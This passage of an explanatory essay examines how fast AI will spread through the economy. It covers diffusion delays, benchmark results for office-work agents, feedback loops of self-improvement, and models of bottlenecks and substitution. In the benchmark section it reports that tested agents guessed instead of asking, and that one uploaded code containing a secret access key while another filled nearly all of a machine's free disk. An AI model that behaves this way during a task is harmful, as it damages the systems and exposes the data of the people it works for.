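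Suppose AI keeps changing, so the firm needs ten people on redesign every year. The other 90 work in the improved way and make 90 × 1.2 = 108 units. Measured productivity settles 8 percent above its starting level, although each production worker is 20 percent more productive. Rapid improvement in AI could therefore prolong the period in which its effects look small.

The J-curve explains how disappointing figures can precede large gains, but it doesn't show that the gains will come. If the redesign fails and the firm goes back to making 100 units, the first two columns of the table are the same. To tell the cases apart, an economist would need to know how much time firms spend on redesign and training, and whether firms that finish then become more productive than similar firms that never started.

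### What follows for governments and countries

Narayanan and Kapoor think the delay lies in putting AI to use, so they want governments to worry less about who invents the best model and more about who can use it. Narayanan recommends investing in what becomes more valuable as automation increases, such as AI literacy, workforce training, digital records, open data and energy supply. This is close to Leigh's list of the roads that AI needs. Narayanan adds that regulation can speed diffusion as well as slow it, and that governments have to avoid both hasty adoption and runaway bureaucracy.

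The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor credit as an influence, applies the same reasoning to rivalry between great powers. He claims that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are the ones that spread it most widely through their economies, even if others invented it. Suppose one country has the best AI, which raises a firm's output by 12 percent, but only 10 percent of its firms use it. Its national output rises by 1.2 percent. A second country has an older system that adds only 8 percent, but 40 percent of its firms use it, so its output rises by 3.2 percent. The argument is about economic gains, and military advantage might work differently, since an army can use a new weapon without waiting for the rest of the economy.

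Their other main recommendation is resilience, which Narayanan takes to include protecting a free press and fair labour markets. He opposes trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because he thinks this would concentrate power and make any shock more sudden.

These recommendations are in some tension with the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor are calm about AI partly because slow diffusion gives institutions time to adjust, and faster diffusion would leave less time. They could reply that they want faster diffusion in low-risk work and continued caution in hospitals and courts. That policy is consistent, but it requires governments to distinguish the two kinds of work and regulate them differently.

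### Whether electricity is the right comparison

Some critics mainly dislike the word "normal". In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk accepts that change is slower than Silicon Valley expects, recalling that in 2017 somebody now famous there pointed at a green field and told him that robots would be building skyscrapers on it in eighteen months. But he thinks that anything on the scale of electricity is still fairly abnormal. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself foresees AI systems to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but their forecast doesn't depend on the word "normal".

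*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the labour market of 2035 may well be recognisable and that Narayanan and Kapoor could be completely right about diffusion. But it argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and is little evidence about the technology they adopt. Earlier technologies helped people carry out their own ideas, whereas AI does some of the thinking. The post also warns that the argument "past predictions of upheaval were wrong, so this one is too" would rule out any change larger than those already seen.

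These are good reasons to doubt that AI is the same kind of thing as electricity. They are weaker reasons to expect quick economic effects, because how fast a hospital changes depends on the hospital as well as the tool. The main question is whether a system that can think needs fewer complements, especially fewer people to instruct and check it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying tasks and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. The LessWrong post compares this with chess, where teams of a person and a computer were once said to beat the best computers, but around 2013 the person stopped adding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that speed is decisive in chess but in few other activities. The post responds with the example of protein structure prediction, where human methods stalled at about 40 percent accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. This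 is a strong counterexample to the claim about speed, but predicting a protein's structure has a checkable answer, unlike deciding what a company should do.

The critique is most damaging on software. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that general AI methods had never come close to removing the need to write product code by hand, citing recommendation systems with around a million lines of code. According to the post, a year later Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had written about 90 percent of its own code. This weakens the limit on innovation, at least for products made mostly of code. The limits on adoption and diffusion remain, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June 2026 that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not.

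Supporters of faster timelines answer the electrification story by arguing, as Second Thoughts explains, that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to adapt the job to them. Start-ups, or countries with light regulation, might also adopt AI quickly and take business from slower rivals, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. This second possibility does not require unusually capable AI. A new firm has no old factory to rebuild, so it can skip much of the dip in the J-curve, although it still has to work out how best to organize itself around AI.

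A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology asked what evidence could refute its thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, all count as normal. The question is a natural one, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call their core claim very weak and almost tautological. Their forecast that diffusion will take decades is easier to refute. When people involved in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. If a large industry reorganised around AI within three or four years and its output clearly jumped, that would count heavily against their forecast. Another reader already cites the growth in AI companies' revenue as a sign that diffusion is faster than they allow.

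The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not their view of the dangers. He argues that AI has abilities that surprise even its developers, in areas such as hacking and biology, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that they never relied on slow diffusion to contain misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and on building resilience. They also doubt that restrictions would hold, since rival states can match the best AI within months, whereas controls on nuclear weapons work partly because bombs need enriched uranium. The claim that AI must wait for its complements is much less reassuring about misuse, because a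 hacker can use networks that already exist.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, sees recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, as the main point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They answered in September 2025 that a system cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. A clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years will take two years whatever model planned it. In a footnote they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. Narayanan (2026) moved this condition into the main argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July. He said the framework is correct unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, but he still denied that any laboratory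 milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes the framework easier to defend but less useful against forecasts of rapid change, because many of those forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement.

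## The view that AI can use existing infrastructure or build its own

A wheel depends on roads and cannot build them. Writers who think the wheel is the wrong comparison argue that capable AI could work in today's offices with existing tools, and could also build whatever was missing. These arguments are independent, since an AI system might fit into any office but be no help in building a power line, or design excellent power lines but be unable to handle routine office work such as filing an expense claim.

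### A worker who needs no new roads

People designed offices, software and machines for other people to use. Instructions are written in ordinary language, forms have labelled boxes, and colleagues will usually answer questions. An AI system that could do what a competent person does with a screen and a keyboard would need about as much as a new employee does: an account, access to the files and somebody to explain the job. Firms regularly hire people without reorganising first. If this argument is right, the complements such a system needs already exist, and the forty years that electric motors took to spread are no guide to how long AI would take.

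Patel relies on this argument when he blames AI's modest use in 2025 on missing capabilities and dismisses talk of slow diffusion as "cope", meaning an excuse. He thinks a capable AI system would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. An employer would also run less risk of a bad hire, because it could start more copies of a model it had already tested. As evidence that no such model existed, he estimated that the AI laboratories' revenue was roughly a ten-thousandth of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he had similarly denied that stodgy management was the reason the largest American companies had not transformed their work with AI.

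Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He recalls a biologist saying at a dinner that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because it isn't worth building one training process for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task. He makes a similar argument about robots. People can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely after a little practice, so he thinks the main thing missing is a mind that learns as they do. He guesses that AI may need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people, and therefore expects modest effects at first and very rapid diffusion afterwards.

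Barnett and colleagues go further, writing that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives, and they expect AI to automate all work. On this view, if an automated worker costs less than a paid one, somebody will profit by supplying whatever is missing for its use. But an inevitable change can still take sixty years, and merchants in the Middle East had a reason to give up carts long before they did. If competing countries all left a profitable use of AI alone for decades, that would be evidence against the claim, but it is very hard to refute because it has no deadline.

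### How reliably AI does office work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), built by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, tests whether AI can use ordinary software well enough to finish a whole piece of work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the system must file an expense claim by reading the guidelines, finding receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, looking up the employee's details in an old report, and entering everything in an outdated web portal. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the system should ask the user about it.

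The benchmark has about 27 checkpoints per task. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, a system completes a task in full only if it passes every checkpoint, and its partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8 percent. The same model had scored 83.5 percent on a version of the older test, so its skill at two-minute tasks carried over poorly to long ones. In Yuan and colleagues' plot of several models' results by task length, no model completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

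Full completion is the better measure of a drop-in worker, because an accounts department will send back an expense claim with the wrong code. The systems forgot constraints they had read earlier, missed messages that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. Some also did damage. One uploaded a software project containing a secret access key. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway.

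Scores then rose quickly. The figures below, all for full completion, come from the benchmark's makers, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page (the data company helped with the benchmark) and the blog of Vellum, a software company, which reproduces Anthropic's own results.

| System | Who reported the result | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues, June | 20.6% |
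| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher entry | 44.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The tasks and the grading changed in August, and Steel.dev, which tracks the results, warns that Anthropic modified them for its run of Fable 5.1. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at its highest setting without explaining why the scores differ by 13 points. Companies also publicise partial scores, which are much higher, such as the 72.6 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. A cautious reading is that the best systems completed between 30 and 45 percent of the tasks by November 2026, up from about 20 percent in June.

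How much such a score is worth to a firm depends on the cost of checking. Take a task that occupies a person for 96 minutes, the benchmark's median. Suppose that checking the AI's attempt takes 20 minutes and that a failed attempt is worthless, so that somebody has to start again. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, the task takes on average

20 + (1 − *p*) × 96 minutes of human time.

At the June score this is 96.2 minutes, and the firm saves nothing. At a score of 44.3 percent it is 73.5 minutes, a saving of about a quarter, and at 95 percent it is 24.8 minutes, a saving of three quarters. An attempt by Opus 4.8 also cost about $72, or about $350 for each task it completed. A firm that kept such work for its staff in mid-2026 therefore chose sensibly, as Patel would expect. The real figures may be more favorable to AI, because a colleague can often finish a half-done job faster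 than start afresh.

AI's mistakes may also be harder to catch. A reader who commented on Patel's essay points out that people misunderstand things in a few familiar ways, so a teacher knows where to look, whereas AI's mistakes are hard to anticipate. Checking only the finished product can miss mistakes made along the way. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent when Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, graded more than 2,800 intermediate goals, compared with 83.4 percent on the original OSWorld, which judges only the result. A drop-in worker must also cope with whatever equipment an office owns. Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, describes a November study in which Hui Shen and colleagues tested AI systems on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web and found that they still trailed people on long tasks.

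These results don't refute Patel, who says the capability is missing. He would be wrong if a system finished long tasks as reliably as skilled staff and for less money, but people at large firms still did nearly all of those tasks several years later.

People who expect slow diffusion can best reply by challenging his comparison with immigrants. A skilled immigrant joins an economy that has spent centuries preparing for human workers, with employment contracts, references, professional licences and courts in which an employee can answer for a mistake. Even so, a foreign doctor may wait years for permission to practise. AI has none of this standing, so its users have to invent an equivalent. Those who expect slow diffusion can also argue that an AI system in an unchanged office resembles an electric motor attached to a factory's old shafts. But this bears more on the size of the gain than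 on its speed. The motor left most of the factory's costs as they were, whereas a drop-in worker would save its employer a salary even if the office stayed the same.

### Fast, but not instant

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with part of each side. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Patel, he said that AI will diffuse much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He accepted that deployment was held up partly because models were not yet reliable enough at using a computer, but he denied that the models' limits explained all of the delay.

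Amodei's best evidence is Claude Code, which a programmer can start using almost immediately. Start-ups and enthusiasts adopt it many months before a large food company does. There, lawyers have to approve the purchase, security staff have to check it, and executives have to explain the cost to managers, who then plan how to introduce it to, say, 3,000 developers. Both can buy the same model, so a missing capability can't easily explain the difference, though it could explain some of it if the large company's software is older and harder to work on. He measures this delay in months, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades.

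He also cites Anthropic's revenue, which by his account went from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Patel estimated in the same conversation that wages worldwide total more than $50 trillion a year, about 5,000 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If that revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would match the world's wages in under four years, so growth must slow, as Amodei acknowledges. He expects growth of three to ten times a year to be possible even when revenue is in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

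Amodei has to bet money on this forecast, because data centres take a year or two to build and he must order computing power before he knows what customers will buy. If revenue grew tenfold a year, it would rise from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If it grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, and a company that had committed to a trillion dollars of computing a year would go bankrupt. He said he was buying less than an unbroken trend would justify, and gave slow diffusion as the reason. He puts about even odds on what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" arriving within one to three years. Trillions in revenue could then take another year or two, or at a stretch five. Medicine would take longer, because companies must manufacture each new drug and regulators must approve it. By his account, the Covid-19 vaccine took about a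 year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio some 50 years after its vaccine.

These numbers make his position easier to refute than most. He would be too optimistic if the trillions had not followed within five years of the geniuses' arrival, and too cautious if they followed within weeks. Those who expect slow diffusion can answer that Anthropic's early customers are the easiest to serve. They are chiefly programmers, whose work is already on a computer and whose mistakes often show up when they run the code. Rapid growth among them is weak evidence about hospitals or courts. Amodei also has a commercial interest in fast growth, although overestimating it would hurt his business.

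*AI as Normal Technology* treats the length of the delay as the main question, but some opponents think it matters less. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that these obstacles could stretch a few years into ten, but argues that this only delays a change that "ends up in the same place". Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the delay matters because institutions use it to adapt.

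### AI that supplies what is missing

The argument so far takes the office as it is. A more ambitious one concerns the things that are not there. Most complements are products of labour. People write the software that links an old database to a new tool, plan the new procedures, teach the staff, fill in the regulator's forms, and draw up the plans for a power station. If AI can do that labour, it can shorten its own wait. The process feeds on itself:

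1. AI systems do some useful work with the complements that exist now.
2. Their owners set some of them to making complements that are missing.
3. The new complements open up uses that were impossible before.
4. Those uses earn money, which pays for more AI labour, and the process returns to step 2.

Wheels could not build the roads they needed. Electric motors helped build the factories that made more motors, but people still had to work out the floor plans.

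Whether the loop takes off depends on how much each round adds. Suppose that 100 AI systems make complements, and that the new uses pay for *g* times as many systems in the next round. If *g* is 0.8, the number of systems falls from 100 to 80 to 64, and the process fades out. If *g* is 1.1, the number grows to 259 after ten rounds. The length of a round matters as much. With *g* at 1.1 and rounds of three months, the number of systems grows by 46 percent a year. If each round has to wait two years for a data centre, it grows by about 5 percent a year. The same technology can therefore spread very quickly or at an ordinary pace, depending on the slowest thing it has to wait for.

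The loop also requires AI to make the complements well enough. Recent results support this for software and for some designs. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has a login screen and an installer. Working with Diode, a circuit board maker, the model also designed three electronic devices, including a speakerphone, and all three worked without changes to the electronics. These are Anthropic's own claims. They also concern products that people already know how to make and that nobody was waiting for, whereas a hospital may lack a procedure suited to its own wards, which no model has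 read about. Diode was also already in the business of making circuit boards, so the designs went to a company that could use them.

AI's own ability to learn might be one of the missing complements. Another reader of Patel's essay suggests that a large group of AI systems could notice which skills its customers need, build training exercises for them and update itself. It might need a thousand times as much practice as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it at once. The same reader admits that this would fail for a skill such as winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. Patel doubts that systems without a child's ability to learn will discover how to give themselves that ability. He compares the plan to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He also expects diminishing returns from learning at work.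 The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal, but the next thousand would learn less.

Another premise is that labour is what the missing complement is short of. This varies a great deal:

| Missing complement | What AI labour could provide | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Links between old and new software | The code | Permission to open the old system |
| Training | Lessons and practice | The staff's time |
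| Regulatory approval | The application | An official's decision, and often a trial |
| New procedures | Drafts and simulations | Managers and workers who follow them |
| Power lines and factories | Designs, and later control of robots | Land, materials and machines |

Amodei gives a small example of the first row. When a company adopts Claude Code, it may have to change security settings or rewrite an old program that checks its software before release. He says the model can do the rewriting, but somebody has to tell it to. People are therefore involved in every round of the loop unless they choose to step aside, and in many firms the people who would have to give the order are also those whose jobs would change. Physical construction also requires machines that can do the building. How quickly factories could produce robots and chips is a separate question.

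It would count against the argument if AI labour were plentiful and good for a long period and the wait for complements did not shorten. For example, if AI drafted nearly every application to a drug regulator for five years and new drugs still took as long to arrive, a shortage of labour was not the cause of the delay. Defenders of slow diffusion predict something close to this, citing clinical trials and unwritten workplace knowledge. Their reply is weakest for start-ups whose product is code, so if AI soon helps build its own complements anywhere, it should do so there first.

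### Whether one project could outgrow the economy

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, debated an extreme form of this loop on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. Hanson expected advances to come from many places and spread between them, so that the whole economy would speed up.

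Yudkowsky argued that an AI system able to redesign itself would use each improvement to make further ones. He compared this with a nuclear pile, in which a small adjustment turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows. In the terms used above, *g* passes 1. He also noted that human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet humans have far more power over the world. If a modest change of design once produced such a large gain in power, he saw no reason why an AI project would need the wider economy to produce another.

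Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which seeks investment to make tools that help it make better tools, and promises to outgrow the rest of the world. Investors would doubt it, because a firm that relies on its own inventions has to match everybody else's combined. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early on-screen editing in the 1960s and deliberately used its own tools to improve its work. The laboratory's ideas spread widely, but it did not take over the industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left his engineers' brains unchanged, so the most important part of the self-improvement loop was missing. In an older essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson had argued more broadly that people who imagine self-sufficient colonies or machines underestimate how much everyone depends on trade.

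Hanson's position would fail if one laboratory pulled steadily away from its rivals. In early 2026 that was not happening, and the leading laboratories were changing places every few months. Patel asked Amodei why the company with the best programming model had gained no lasting lead from it. Amodei answered that the models had sped up his company's work by only about 5 percent six months earlier and by 15 to 20 percent at the time of the interview, so the effect had only just become large enough to matter. He expected the advantage to grow gradually. In November 2026 Snorkel AI's site listed the top three systems on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam, from three different companies, at 46.9, 46.7 and 45.9 percent. These close scores fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, but they are not decisive, because Yudkowsky expects the break only after AI can do most of the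 work of improving itself. Public scores also would not reveal the lead of a laboratory that kept its best system for its own research.

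## The view that the scarcest input limits the effect

Many poor cities lack clean drinking water, although engineers know how to supply it. Fukuyama recalls a talk in which an engineer from a leading AI company suggested that advanced AI would soon solve the problem. Fukuyama answers that the obstacles are political and social. Residents don't want to pay more for water. Unionised workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation, business owners don't want their streets torn up for pipes, and the finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In some places armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who gets in their way.

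The binding constraint is economists' term for the input whose shortage currently limits output. Adding more of any other input does little. Fukuyama thinks intelligence is not the binding constraint on growth today, since humanity already has more brainpower than ever. Suppose a new water system takes one year to design, six to finance and approve, and three to build. An AI system that designs it instantly shortens the project from ten years to nine. If it also halves the building time, the project takes seven and a half years. The six years of political work on financing and approval remain unless AI can change what people want or what they have to give up.

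A superintelligent machine might be able to overcome some of these obstacles, because several of them are partly about cost. Fukuyama goes too far when he writes that it would have no way of doing so. If AI made pipes cheaper and quicker to lay, the minister would need less money and the streets would reopen sooner. A reader of his essay adds that investors push changes through when they see a profit, as with green energy projects in the United States under a government that denies climate change. The gangs are a harder case, since a cheaper public supply would threaten their income even more.

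### How a scarce input caps output

The elasticity of substitution is a number for how easily one input can replace another. Let *A* be the intelligence available to an economy, from people and machines together, and let *B* be everything else, such as materials, equipment and official consent. Set both to 1 today and give them equal weight. If the elasticity is σ, output is

Y = (0.5 × A^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 × B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

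The formula becomes simpler for particular values of σ. When σ is 0.5, it reduces to

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B),

and when σ is 2, it reduces to

Y = (0.5√A + 0.5√B)².

With *B* fixed at 1, a tenfold increase in intelligence gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 1.82 in the first case. Even infinite intelligence only removes the term 0.5/*A*, which leaves 1/0.5 = 2. In the second case, the same tenfold increase gives about 4.3, a hundredfold increase gives about 30, and there is no ceiling.

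| Elasticity | Output when A = 10 | Output when A = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

Two people can agree on how capable AI will become and still disagree about whether it will double the size of the economy or multiply it by thirty. They may assume different values for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and if it is above 1, enough intelligence can make up for almost any shortage.

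The same formula gives the marginal return to intelligence, which is the extra output from adding a little more of it. With an elasticity of 0.5 and *A* already at 10, doubling *A* again raises output from 1.82 to 1.90, or about 5 percent. Doubling *B* instead raises it to 3.33, or about 83 percent. The marginal return to intelligence is low here because intelligence is already plentiful compared with everything else. It will also differ between kinds of work. Fukuyama points out that software companies grow easily because they rarely have to manufacture new devices, whereas companies that make physical objects reach diminishing returns much sooner. He thinks two decades of software have misled people about how far intelligence alone can go.

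The formula fits politics less well than materials. A city council that refuses a permit stops the project completely, so for that project the elasticity is zero. But a council elsewhere may approve a similar project, and investment can move there. World output could then rise quickly while the residents of Fukuyama's city still buy their water from gangs. His example is stronger evidence that AI's benefits will be uneven than that they will be small overall.

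### Whether thinking can replace experiments

In science, the scarce input may be experimental data. Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, argues this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can find out how a cell ages by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they don't contain the answer. Researchers need experiments, and a cell's metabolism sets how long those take. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

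Kelly argues that AI could not avoid slow experiments by simulating them. He says a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that researchers still have to check the result against the real thing at the real thing's speed. Adding detail to make the simulation trustworthy slows it down. A model of every molecule in the human body would run more slowly than the body itself.

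Kelly grants that simulations can pick out the most promising paths, and this may matter more than he allows. Suppose that developing a treatment takes eight rounds of six-month experiments, or four years. A system that chooses experiments better might need only three rounds, or eighteen months. It couldn't finish in less than six months, the length of one round, but it would still save more than half the time. AlphaFold is a real example, since biologists can now often use its predicted protein structures where they once needed long laboratory work. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, which fits Kelly's view that the data had to come first.

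His argument is good against the idea that a superintelligent system would make great discoveries on the day it was switched on, but it has less bearing on forecasts of five or ten years. Amodei, for example, already expects manufacturing and regulation to delay new medicines after the arrival of his "country of geniuses". Agglomerations' *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* starts from the same phrase and warns that new ideas will keep meeting barriers to implementation. Rich countries have already added a great many researchers without a matching rise in growth, contrary to standard economic models in which more researchers bring more growth.

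### What economists know about the number

Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital, meaning machines and buildings, and labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, collect several estimates, all below 1. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues review many earlier studies and find an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5.

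Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford use a slightly different number, the elasticity between the tasks that make up production. They set it at 0.3 because they reason that it must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. When labour becomes expensive, firms hand some tasks over to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

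Their other evidence comes from computers. If the elasticity is below 1, an input that becomes much more plentiful should earn a smaller share of income, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. In the example above, intelligence starts with half of all income. After the tenfold increase, its share is 9 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and 76 percent if it is 2. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as a chip of the 1970s. The share of American private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent.

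This is good evidence about the computers of the past forty years, which could do only some tasks and needed people for the rest. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly everything a person does. None of the estimates measures how well intelligence replaces materials or political consent. The elasticity may also change as AI improves. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that includes such bottlenecks, uses one constant value for how well AI and human work substitute for each other, but acknowledges that the real pattern is probably more complex and changes over time. If AI keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful in the coming years while businesses spend a growing share of their income on it, the elasticity is probably above 1, at least for the work AI does.

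### Weak links in the whole economy

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors where productivity rises fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors where it rises slowly take up more of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this to AI. Once food is cheap, even a very large improvement in farming adds little to total output, and growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

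The same problem can affect research. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on their chapter to argue that automating most of the steps in producing ideas has a very different effect from automating all of them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

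Jones and Tonetti turn this into a model with numbers. Production needs a fixed list of tasks, and a machine or a person can do each one. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, but the tasks cannot easily stand in for one another. Economists call the tasks in such a model *weak links*, because the worst of them limits the whole chain. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share *s* of income. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

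(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. Infinite software would therefore raise output by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work that could be done remotely at a computer accounts for a third of output. Infinite productivity in that work would raise total output by about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 (the paper gives 18), by 50 percent at 0.5 and by 238 percent at 0.75. These figures leave out the further gain from replaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, as many of them could.

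Jones and Tonetti also simulate the next century, with machines gradually taking over tasks in both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of the American private economy since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Growth then keeps accelerating, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need a person. Real incomes can't be infinite, so the model must stop being a useful description before that point. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

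Whether growth takes off depends on how strongly automation feeds back into itself, much as the number *g* did for AI that builds its own complements. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for this feedback. For the private economy it is

(0.5% + 1.7% / (1 − σ)) / 3%,

where 1.7 percent is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At an elasticity of 0.3 the result is 0.98, just below the threshold of 1 above which growth explodes. At 0.5, with the other figures unchanged, it is 1.3. The elasticity can thus decide whether growth ever explodes, but it does not make an explosion imminent. With a feedback of 1.3 and growth starting at 2 percent, another rough formula in the paper puts the explosion more than 160 years away. In the computer case, machines take over 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and the same formula gives 23 years, though the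 full simulation takes about 40. How quickly machines learn new tasks matters at least as much as the elasticity.

The estimate of that speed is also the weakest part of the evidence. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in the private economy in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which implies that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 points. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its results have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier version in which output is 4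 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

### When one bad task spoils the rest

Weak links can also limit what AI does within a single job. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a product's value depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. Ten tasks done at 90 percent quality give a product worth about 35 percent of a perfect one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Perfecting nine of them raises the figure to 90 percent.

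In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to workers who divide their time between several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. In an invented example, a job has three tasks, and a perfect product is worth 1,000 coins. A worker's quality on a task equals the fraction of the day spent on it. A machine does any of the tasks at a quality of 0.8 and costs 200 coins a day.

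| Tasks given to machines | Worker's quality on each remaining task | Value of the product | Value after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 37 | 37 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 640 | 240 |
| 3 | no worker | 512 | −88 |

Buying one machine leaves the firm worse off than buying none, but buying two leaves it much better off. A firm that tried AI on one task and gave up would be right that automating that task alone wasn't worthwhile, but it would miss the gain from automating two together. The worker also becomes more valuable. With two machines, the firm could pay up to 240 coins a day for someone to do the last task well, compared with 37 before. The figures are extreme because quality in this example rises in direct proportion to time, but Gans and Goldfarb derive the same three results in general: automating one task changes the return to automating others, firms may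 have to automate several tasks at once, and wages can rise when machines do part of a job.

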